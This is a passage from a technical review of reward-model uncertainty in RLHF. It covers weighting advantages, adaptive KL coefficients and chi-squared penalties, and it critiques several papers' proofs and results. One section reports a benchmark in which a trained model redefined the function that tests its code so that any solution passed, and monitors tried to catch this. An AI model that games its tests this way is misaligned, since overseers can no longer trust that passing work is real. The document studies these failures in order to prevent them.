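| Ordinary GRPO | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 | 1.66 |
| 10 | −0.22 | −0.77 | −1.44 | 0.40 |
| 13.0 | −0.50 | −1.75 | −3.24 | 0.07 |
| 13.2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

UARM discourages the good answer more strongly than GRPO does until the noise reaches about 13. As the misjudged answer becomes more uncertain, the estimated signal variance falls, and dividing by a smaller τ increases the reliable answers' advantages. Once the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the scores, the signal variance drops to its floor and the group stops contributing to training. A 1.5% increase in one answer's estimated noise is enough to shrink the update from nearly its largest size to almost zero.

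A 90% interval from about 9 to 31 around the score of 20 is wide enough for this to happen, because of the doubled standard deviation. Small groups make it more likely. With four normally distributed scores, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 82%, so subtracting even a correct noise variance will often give a negative number. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a method for binary rewards, also has to clip a variance estimate that can turn negative.

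Using the reliability weights to compute the mean corrects the sign of the good answer's advantage. With a noise standard deviation of 10 for the misjudged answer, the weighted mean is 6.1 instead of 9. The good answer's advantage becomes 0.42 and the misjudged answer's becomes 0.50, so training now encourages both, though it still encourages the misjudged answer slightly more.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, analyze this problem in general. They consider a group in which all responses score 0 except one unreliable response with a high score. For a group of 16 in which the unreliable response has a weight of 0.01, their formulas give these advantages:

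| Method | Each reliable response | Unreliable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| Weights applied after GRPO | −0.26 | 0.04 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation | −0.03 | 0.39 |
| STAR-GRPO (largest possible size) | 0.0007 | 0.01 |

If the weights are applied after normalization, the unreliable response still distorts the advantages of the fifteen reliable ones. Using the weights to compute both the mean and the standard deviation mostly corrects this, but it also shrinks the standard deviation, which makes the unreliable response's advantage ten times as large as when the weights are applied after normalization. STAR-GRPO avoids this problem by fitting one scale for the whole batch and limiting the influence of extreme scores.

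It also multiplies each group's advantages by the group's average weight. Without that factor, weights used only in the mean and standard deviation have no effect when they are all equal, because halving every weight leaves both unchanged. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a related problem with adding a second, less trusted reward with a small coefficient. If only the second reward varies within a group, GRPO's normalization cancels the coefficient, so that reward has its full effect on the group.

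### Where training ends

Weights change the size of each push, but they don't necessarily change where the pushes lead. This is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response and follows the exact gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies the same simplified setting, known as a tabular softmax policy. With weights w(y), a baseline b and no KL penalty, the logit of response y changes at a rate proportional to

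π(y) · [g(y) − average of g], where g(y) = w(y) · (r(y) − b)

and the average is over the policy's own responses. Training comes to rest when g is the same for every response that the policy still gives.

Suppose b is the policy's own mean reward and all weights are positive. At least one of the remaining responses scores at or above the mean and at least one scores at or below it, so their g values can't be all positive or all negative. If g is the same for all of them, it must therefore be zero, which means they all have the same reward. Such a policy is stable only if that reward is the highest available. Otherwise, a better-scoring response with even a tiny probability has a positive g, and its probability grows.

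So whatever the weights are, training can only settle stably on the response with the highest proxy reward. If that response is overrated, giving it a weight of 0.01 delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

With a fixed baseline m, training instead ends at the response with the highest w · (r − m). In the earlier example, with m = 0.5, this value is 0.4 for the essay and 0.3 for the dialogue, so the policy ends up writing essays, whereas it ends up writing dialogues when the baseline is its own mean reward. The choice of baseline makes no difference on average in ordinary training. It matters here because w · ∇ log π no longer averages to zero when each response has its own weight, so the baseline becomes part of the objective.

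GRPO's baseline is the mean reward of a sampled group, which is close to the policy's mean reward, and many implementations for reasoning tasks have no KL penalty. In those implementations, UARM's weights probably change mainly how the policy develops during training, with little effect on the policy it converges to. The weights can still help if training stops well before convergence. Their effect is also less certain for a language model, because its parameters affect many responses at once.

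### The same effect as a larger KL coefficient

As described earlier, weights do move the end point if they multiply the advantage A but not the KL penalty. Write ℓ for log(π/π_ref). Then

w · A − β · ℓ = w · [A − (β/w) · ℓ]

The right-hand side is an update with a KL coefficient of β/w and a step scaled by w. With β = 0.05, a response with a weight of 0.2 has an effective coefficient of 0.25. Giving uncertain responses less weight therefore regularizes them more strongly.

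In practice, the step may not stay smaller. Most trainers use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients, and Gao and colleagues note that it is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If weights average one half throughout training, Adam largely restores the step size, but the doubled KL coefficient remains. Differences in weight between responses and between prompts still affect the update.

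When the weights vary, the choice of baseline also affects the result. In the essay and dialogue example, the fixed baseline of 0.5 left the essay slightly ahead, at 35% to 32%. If the baseline is instead the policy's own mean reward, which settles at about 0.82, the dialogue leads by 35% to 32%. Raising the baseline reduces the essay's weighted advantage more than the dialogue's, because the essay has the larger weight.

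Like down-weighting samples, PPO's clipping is equivalent to a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the two give exactly the same gradient. The penalty's coefficient for each sample is zero until clipping would stop the update, and then it takes the value that cancels the advantage. This penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, whereas the penalty scaled by β measures distance from the reference policy.

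### Noise that only slows learning

The end-point result suggests that some kinds of noise need no correction beyond patience. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for tasks where an imperfect checker accepts or rejects each answer. They summarize the checker by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. In their model of GRPO without a KL penalty, the probability p of an incorrect answer changes at the rate

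−η · J · p²(1 − p)² / (standard deviation of the reward)

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls to zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is negative, p rises to one. At J = 0 the policy has no direction to follow.

They tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

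The delay can be long. With a perfect checker, the error rate p eventually shrinks like 1/t², where t is training time, so cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the training time by about 3. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, p shrinks like 1/t, and the same improvement multiplies the time by 10.

If the trainer knows the checker's error rates, correcting the rewards is more direct than down-weighting them. Subtracting the share of incorrect answers that the checker accepts from each reward, then dividing by J, gives a reward that matches the true reward on average. Here J is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of incorrect answers accepted. *Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects noisy rewards so that the expected gradient matches the gradient from clean rewards. The match is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the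 standard deviation. However, dividing by a small J also magnifies the noise.

Overoptimization begins when error rates are not uniform. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and every answer that uses a certain trick. At the start, half of the answers are correct and 1% use the trick, so J is 0.78 and the policy improves. As ordinary wrong answers disappear, the trick accounts for a growing share of the wrong answers, and J approaches −0.1. Once J is negative, the policy shifts from correct answers to the trick. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, in which case the sign of J gives only the current direction of learning.

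Positive weights can't reverse this shift in the long run, because the trick has the highest expected score. To stop it, a trainer needs a KL penalty, a lower reward for the trick, or a way to end training in time.

### Penalizing flagged responses or dropping them

*Steering RL Training*, a post on a benchmark for interventions against reward hacking, compares penalizing responses that a monitor flags as suspicious with removing them from the update. The penalty equals the reward for a correct solution. The benchmark trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that have a loophole. The model can define its own version of the function that tests its code, and any solution then passes. Without an intervention, the trained model exploited the loophole in 79% of test problems. Each of the two interventions ran with three random seeds.

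With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced the cheating to about 0% and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. Both also led to better programming than training in an environment without the loophole, for reasons that remain unclear.

Some cheating remained even though the monitor removed every instance of it from training. According to the post, this is because dropping a response doesn't discourage related behavior. Some correct solutions also tried to redefine the test function, and these attempts became more common during training. Penalizing cheating discouraged these attempts too.

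The gap was wider with imperfect monitors. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and in one run with penalties. With a language model as the monitor, which caught 85–95% of the cheating but was only about 50% accurate overall, the policy learned to cheat in two of the three runs with dropping.

The end-point result helps to explain this. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of cheating responses. The trainer drops those, but the other 10% keep their full reward, so on average the policy still moves toward cheating, only more slowly. With penalties, the detected responses push the policy away from cheating.

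When the monitor is wrong, penalizing a response does more harm than dropping it, because the penalty discourages good code. At equal monitor accuracy, runs that dropped responses solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than runs that penalized them.

The methods also fail in different ways. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the responses, and the few cheating responses it missed then made up a large part of each small batch. Setting weights close to zero for most of a batch is likely to cause the same problem. Penalties fail when they are too small. If a penalty equals the reward for passing and the monitor misses 10% of cheating, a cheating response still earns a tenth of the reward on average, which can be more than an honest attempt at a hard problem earns.

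The benchmark tests a yes-or-no flag for one kind of cheating, so it provides little evidence about continuous weights based on reward uncertainty. It still provides useful evidence about what happens when training excludes a bad response instead of penalizing it.

### Training with weighted advantages

UARM's published results don't include a trained policy. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but their limitations section leaves a broader evaluation of policy training to future work. Their experiments measure how well the reward model predicts ratings on the half of the test responses about which it is most certain:

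| Dataset | Random half, ordinary model (R²) | Best rival method (R²) | UARM (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

R² is the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain. The improvements over the best rival methods are modest and could come from better predictions, a better ranking by certainty, or both. The test also leaves out the uncertain half, where the weights would make the most difference.

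The most informative trial of reweighting is by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They focus on the sign of the advantage, because it determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. For each response they compute how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to flip that sign:

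Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the reward model's embedding of the response and h̄ is the group's average embedding. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. It needs neither an ensemble nor the preference data, and it adds almost nothing to training time.

Multiplied out, the formula moves every advantage toward zero by ε · ‖h − h̄‖, and past zero if the advantage is smaller than that. The weight can therefore be negative, unlike a reliability weight. The researchers set ε so that a chosen share of each batch gets a negative weight. The best share for their smallest policy was 40%, so training pushed two in five responses in the opposite direction from the one the reward model's scores indicated. With a share of 10%, the method did no better than training without weights.

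They compared the final policies with reference answers, using a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model. All the methods used Dr. GRPO or built on it. These are the win rates:

| Task and policy | Before training | No weights | UWO | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
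| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO ranked first in five of the six settings, though several of the competing methods' results come from a single seed. A judge from an unrelated model family ranked the methods in the same order for the Pythia 1B policy.

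The large gain for that policy comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. Without weights, its win rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%. With SignCert-PO, it peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The method adds 39 points at the end of training but only about 6 at the peak. The comparison is fair to the baseline, because the researchers tried six KL coefficients for it and kept the one with the best gold win rate. SignCert-PO also depends on the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the weights.

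In an ablation, the researchers replaced ‖h − h̄‖ with a constant, so that the weight depended only on the size of the advantage. The win rate was 54.3%, 85% of the way from the unweighted result to the full method. Most of this gain therefore comes from moving every advantage by the same amount, regardless of how uncertain the reward is for that response.

The negative weights may explain why this works, since the result about end points holds only for positive weights. When a policy has nearly settled on one kind of response, most advantages are small, and SignCert-PO reverses the sign of many of them. It then discourages responses that score slightly above average and encourages those slightly below, which should keep the policy from concentrating further. This would limit optimization in general, much as a KL penalty does.

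Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate also didn't always produce better answers. The 1-billion-parameter reward model overfitted when trained on about 20 times as much preference data. SignCert-PO still raised the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses from 60% to as much as 69%, but the win rate fell from 64% to between 43% and 56%, depending on the setting. These runs used one seed each.

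The trial also counts against subtracting a penalty from the reward. UWO left the Pythia 1B policy worse than before training, and one of its summaries mostly repeated the word "help". Using three larger reward models did not improve the result. The earlier PPO experiments had sharply different results. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion from that division can't be the cause. However, UWO was a rival method in this trial, and its result could depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned its penalty.

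Two other trials use disagreement between language models that act as judges. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with judges scoring each answer against a rubric. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. The paper's method, RaRE, drops answers on which the judges disagree strongly and gives more weight to confident judges. Training with RaRE beat training with any single judge on both test sets, though this result reflects the combined effect of both changes.

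Tian and colleagues tested STAR-GRPO on medical questions, also with a 4-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini scored answers against a rubric, and this score was the reward. A second model, from Google's Gemini family, scored the same answers without the rubric. If the reward exceeded the second score by more than about 0.16, the answer's weight fell quickly, to 0.18 for a gap of 0.25. A third model, which played no part in training, judged the results:

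| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Share of rubric points that only the training judge credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

A trainer would hope to see a lower training reward with a higher independent score. But the figures come from one late checkpoint, so the GRPO policy may have been better earlier. STAR-GRPO also used a second judge's score for every answer, which GRPO did not have. Training ordinary GRPO on the average of the two judges' scores would show how much of the gain comes from weighting the gradient.

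## Raising the KL coefficient where the reward is uncertain

Trainers often let the KL coefficient β change during training, but usually for reasons unrelated to reward uncertainty. An "adaptive" coefficient may hold the KL divergence near a target, grow with the size of the reward, or grow with the reward's uncertainty.

The oldest kind is a controller. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and adjusted β as training went on:

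e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β → β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The rule doesn't use the reward. If the policy's KL divergence stays below the target, the controller lowers β until the divergence reaches the target, whether or not the reward model is still accurate at that distance.

A controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an ablation in which PPO's reward began to drop midway through training, after the policy had moved far from its starting point and the KL term had grown until it dominated the reward. The reward that fell was the proxy reward, so this wasn't overoptimization. PPO's own adaptive penalty, which Colletti and Holzinger describe, measures distance from the policy that generated the current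 batch, not from the starting policy.

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train a model to find the right element in a screenshot, with rewards computed by fixed rules. It multiplies β for each response by that response's reward divided by the highest possible reward. This factor never exceeds 1, so it can only weaken the penalty, and it does so most for low-scoring responses. Accuracy was 85.6% with a fixed coefficient of 0.0001 and 87.4% with the factor added. But lowering the coefficient to 0.000001 while keeping the factor gave 77.5%, against 84.7% with no penalty. A penalty that small should have almost no effect, so accuracy seems to vary between runs by more than the 1.8 points gained from the factor.

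### Weighting each log-ratio by its variance

Banerjee and colleagues do use reward uncertainty. They multiply each response's log-ratio by the variance σ² of its reward, so that the objective becomes the average over the policy's responses of

r − βσ² · log(π/π_ref)

To find the best policy for one prompt, differentiate the average with respect to each response's probability. At the optimum, all these derivatives equal the same constant λ, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help:

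r − βσ² · log(π/π_ref) − βσ² = λ

Solving for π gives

π = (π_ref/e) · exp((r − λ)/(βσ²))

The extra −βσ² arises because the probability appears twice, once as a weight in the average and once inside the logarithm. If all responses have equal variance, this term merges into λ and the result is the ordinary optimum. Otherwise it remains. Oddly, as a response's variance then grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the response's probability approaches π_ref/e, about 37% of its reference value.

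A variance-weighted KL divergence can be negative, unlike an ordinary one. The log-ratio of a response is negative when the policy produces it less often than the reference policy does. A large variance magnifies that negative term, so the policy receives a bonus for avoiding uncertain responses.

PPO changes this result if the weighted log-ratio sits inside the reward. Training then treats the log-ratio as a fixed number, and the update lacks the term −βσ² · ∇ log π. That term averages to zero when all variances are equal, but not otherwise. Without it, training comes to rest when r − βσ² · log(π/π_ref) has the same value ν for every response, so

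π = π_ref · exp((r − ν)/(βσ²))

This is the tethering rule from the four-response example, and responses with very uncertain rewards now return to exactly their probabilities under π_ref. Banerjee and colleagues took most of their settings from TRL, a training library whose PPO subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, so their training probably moves toward this policy.

Their published optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)), with a normalizing constant outside the exponential, so it matches neither of these. The proof mistakenly divides each response's term by its own βσ² before maximizing, which changes the answer unless all the variances are equal. Under the published formula, adding a constant c to every reward multiplies each response's probability by exp(c/(βσ²)), which differs between responses. Human comparisons cannot determine c, as the opening section explained, so the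 formula's policy depends on an arbitrary number.

In the four-response example, with β = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Formula | Essay | Dialogue | One-liner | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published optimum | .94 | .03 | .02 | .01 |
| Published optimum, all rewards lowered by 2 | .01 | .67 | .00 | .32 |
| Weighted log-ratio inside the reward | .50 | .34 | .01 | .16 |
| Exact optimum of the weighted objective | .79 | .14 | .01 | .06 |

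Lowering every reward by 2 turns a policy that nearly always writes essays into one that mostly writes dialogues. The last two rows don't change under such a shift, because ν and λ absorb it. In the last row, the weighted "divergence" is −0.47, so the penalty raises the objective instead of lowering it.

The paper compares its optimum to the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance. The corrected formula is closer to the original, since the Sharpe ratio counts only the return above that of a safe asset, and r − ν is likewise a reward above a baseline. (The Sharpe ratio then divides by the standard deviation, though, and not by the variance.)

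Another problem is that reward models can disagree about the overall level of the scores for a prompt while implying identical preferences, as the opening section explained. The resulting variance is the same for every response, so subtracting it from the rewards would change nothing, but multiplying β by it needlessly holds the policy near the reference. Banerjee and colleagues found that their reward models also disagree substantially about the difference between preferred and rejected answers. But the method weights the log-ratio by the variance of the raw score, so both kinds of disagreement raise the coefficient.

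### What the theorems establish

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a variance-aware policy is less likely than an ordinary one to earn less true reward than the reference policy. The proof covers a simpler problem than KL training. Both policies maximize the estimated reward within a limited distance of the reference policy. This distance is the sum of squared changes in the responses' probabilities, except that for the variance-aware policy each squared change is first multiplied by the variance of that response's reward. The proof assumes that the reward errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that the trainer knows their variances.

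The proof doesn't require the probabilities to sum to one, and this distorts the size of the risk. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 10 and 11, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The proof's formula puts the risk at practically zero, because it allows both probabilities to rise at once. A real policy can raise one probability only by lowering the other, so it does worse than the reference policy whenever the errors reverse the order of the two estimates, which happens 24% of the time.

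Correcting the theorem so that the changes in probability sum to zero alters both policies but not the conclusion. The same inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) still shows that the variance-aware policy has the lower risk, as long as no probability reaches zero. That condition is unrealistic for a language model, because almost every response has a probability so close to zero that any noticeable reduction would bring it to zero.

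Neither risk in the proof depends on how far the policies move. A tighter limit on distance makes losses smaller but not less frequent, so the protection comes entirely from the direction of movement. That direction is only as good as the variance estimates, which have a typical relative error of 47% with an ensemble of ten, even for normally distributed scores. It is also doubtful that errors are independent across responses, because a reward model that overrates one long answer probably overrates others, and separate variances for each response don't capture these shared errors.

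Another of their theorems gives a lower bound on the true improvement, equal to the estimated improvement minus k standard deviations of its error (the paper writes β for k, but k is not a KL coefficient). With N prompt–response pairs, the stated probability that the bound holds is at least 1 − exp(−N/k²), but the proof leads to 1 − exp(−k²/N). The printed version can't be right, because it makes the bound nearly certain when k is close to zero and the trainer subtracts almost nothing.

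With the corrected formula, k must be about 1.73 · √N for 95% confidence. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, k is about 1,730. An exact calculation for normal errors lowers this to about 1,000, but k still grows with √N. For a single prompt with the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses mentioned earlier, k would be around 10²³⁵.

In the four-response example, N is 4, so k should be about 3.5. But once k exceeds 1.77, no change in the probabilities raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty, so the best policy is the reference policy.

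### Eighty policies per method

To measure risk directly, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version for every combination of policy and reward model. They then compared each policy's average true reward with that of the reference policy.

GPT-2's training reward was the average of ten reward heads on a shared, frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. For the other policies, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, the rewards came from large language models prompted to judge how pleasing a text would seem to a diverse population. For each text, the judge gave an interval between 1 and 100. The training reward was a random number from that interval, and the true reward was the interval's midpoint.

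| Policy and reward model | Reduction in variance between runs | Below reference, ordinary PPO | Below reference, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 6.3-fold | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.3-fold | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0-fold | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0-fold | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5-fold | 29% | 24% |
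| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5-fold | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5-fold | 29% | 24% |

The average true reward did not differ significantly between the methods in any setting. The methods differed in the spread of true reward, and therefore in the share of runs that ended below the reference policy. The paper reports a significant reduction in that share in all seven settings, but the three smallest reductions are not significant. With 80 runs per method, the p-value is about 0.19 for a drop from 48% to 41%, not the reported 0.028, and about 0.24 for a drop from 29% to 24%.

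The experiment cannot show overoptimization for the prompted judges, because the random error averages zero for every text and is drawn anew each time training scores a response. The expected update is therefore the same as with the true reward, and the noise only adds random variation to individual runs. Larger batches would also reduce this variation, as would using the midpoint of the interval, which the trainer already has and which is the true reward by definition.

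These policies also hardly improved. If the runs' results are roughly normally distributed, the shares below the reference imply average gains of less than a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale. The learning rate listed for Qwen is 3.14 × 10⁻⁹. With Adam, a thousand steps at that rate would change each weight by about three millionths, which seems too little to make the methods differ at all. The listed rate may be a misprint.

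The GPT-2 experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF because its reward errors are real and persist throughout training. The comparison also looks fair on distance from the reference policy, since the researchers set the KL coefficient to 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-aware version so that both stayed about equally far from it. On benchmark answers, the ensemble's variances ranged from about 3 to 14, which would put the variance-aware version's effective coefficient between 0.15 and 0.7.

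Still, all 160 GPT-2 policies trained against the same ensemble, so the result reflects chance differences between training runs when the reward errors stay the same. The theorem is about the probability that a random draw of reward errors misleads the policy, and measuring that would take many separately trained reward models. The runs lasted 192 steps, and the paper gives no overoptimization curves, so a later decline could have gone unnoticed.

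Another test supports the idea that differences in variance drive the effect. When the researchers narrowed the judge's scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances became more alike, and the method reduced the spread between runs 1.8-fold instead of 4.5-fold. If the variances were equal, the method would be ordinary PPO with a different β.

The Mistral and Qwen runs also used a controller with a KL target of 0.7, so they combined two kinds of adaptive coefficient. This makes sense because variance weighting is sensitive to the units of the reward, and a controller that measures the ordinary KL divergence compensates by adjusting β. The variances then affect only how the policy divides its movement among responses.

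### Heavy-tailed errors

Banerjee and colleagues name heavy-tailed errors among the conditions that could make their penalty too weak or too strong. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Such errors can also make an ordinary KL penalty fail badly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

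Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³. The reference policy then exceeds a score of 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so 1% of the time scores about 10 points higher on average, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 responses gains as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

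If the extreme scores are errors, these policies are no better than the reference policy. A larger β doesn't solve the problem, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no upper limit. Holding KL at a fixed target doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues think the true improvement would then probably be close to zero, because making the errors more extreme raises the reward without increasing the KL.

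A coefficient that grows with uncertainty could help here. In the tethering rule, the exponent (r − ν)/(βσ²) stays bounded if the variance grows at least in proportion to the most extreme rewards, so no response can dominate the policy. This requires the uncertainty estimate to be very large wherever the reward is. Limiting the reward to a fixed range is simpler and also works, although it discards real differences if true quality also has extreme values.

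Reward models in use may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for text from a chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 1.9 points above average but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

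They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, lowering β raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues' gold rewards nevertheless fell, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. Selecting for a very high score then picks mediocre responses with lucky errors. As the threshold rises, their average quality approaches 1 standard deviation above the mean and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out to 1.)

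That example is a good argument for using response-level uncertainty. A uniform KL penalty does not distinguish a mediocre response whose score is too high by chance from an excellent one with the same score, but in this example the variance separates them perfectly.

### A chi-squared penalty

Some theorists would replace the KL divergence instead of adjusting its coefficient. The chi-squared divergence is

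χ² = Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref

summed over responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is a better measure of how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's responses is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses.

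KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 10 points and scores all others correctly, and the reference policy gives that response once in a million times. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is then 0.01. A policy that gives the response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 1 nat from the reference, but its average error is 1 point, which is 100 times the root-mean-square error. The chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, and its square root matches that factor of 100.

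A chi-squared penalty is also related to variance weighting. Suppose each response's reward is the average of its own independent ratings, and the n rated responses came from the reference policy. A response then has about n · π_ref ratings, so the variance of its average rating is proportional to 1/(n · π_ref). Putting this variance into the weighted squared distance from Banerjee and colleagues' theorem gives χ²/n, up to a constant. The chi-squared penalty therefore uses rarity under the reference policy as its measure of uncertainty. It needs no ensemble, but it can't account for a reward model that generalizes well to some rare responses and badly to others.

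Huang and colleagues combine half the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence. Writing z for π/π_ref, the optimal policy satisfies

β · (z + log z) = r − constant

Under KL alone, the left-hand side is β · log z. If rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.1, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 11 under the mixed penalty, compared with 22,000 under KL alone. For small changes, the mixed penalty behaves like a KL penalty with twice the coefficient, because z is close to 1 + log z when z is near 1. In the four-response example with β = 1, the mixed penalty puts 44% on the dialogue, and KL with twice the coefficient puts 46% there.

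They use this penalty in a one-line change to direct preference optimization, and prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy that the data cover well. The bound on how far it falls short depends on only the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence, as in the guarantees for subtracting uncertainty. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a trainer doesn't know.

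The guarantee is much weaker at the distances that policies travel in RLHF. By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), which is about 9 million at 16 nats, where gold reward peaked in the invented curve from the opening section. The error on the policy's responses could then be 3,000 times the error on the reference policy's, so the bound is almost uninformative. A chi-squared penalty strong enough to make the bound useful would stop training after a few nats.

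With chi-squared regularization, a trainer can also set a single coefficient from one overall measure of uncertainty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a proxy reward by its correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. They derive a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with a coefficient equal to the proxy reward's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). In their experiments, which included traffic control, blood glucose management and RLHF, chi-squared regularization tended to be less sensitive to the coefficient than KL and often gave a higher true reward.

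Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximize the worst case over all true rewards that have the given correlation. With rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, the true improvement is at least

ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the gain in proxy reward. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty now has a strength of √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which grows without limit as the correlation falls to zero, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficient never exceeds the proxy's standard deviation. That makes sense, since an uncorrelated proxy reward gives no reason to move at all.

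For normally distributed scores, a gain of 1.9 standard deviations requires a chi-squared divergence of about 9.9. The bound guarantees a true improvement of 0.63 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement if the correlation is below about 0.8. A trainer could estimate the correlation from human ratings of the reference policy's responses, but couldn't tell from a single correlation which responses have unreliable scores.

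### Recent recipes with and without a KL term

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether to keep the KL term, and many for reasoning tasks leave it out. Kang and colleagues' results suggest why this is tempting when rules compute the reward. Removing their default KL penalty of 0.04 raised accuracy from 83.4% to 84.7%. A tiny penalty did slightly better than none, but the difference is no larger than the apparent variation between their runs.

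Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, keep the KL term when training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images and text. Their coefficient depends on the difficulty of the problem, and they lower it wherever the policy has been unsure of its next words for several tokens in a row. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 53.4% with ordinary GRPO to 54.7%. They loosen the penalty where the policy is uncertain, while Banerjee and colleagues tighten it where the reward is uncertain. A policy that is unsure how to continue may need room to explore, and if a program can check the final answer, exploring is unlikely to lead it to exploit the reward.

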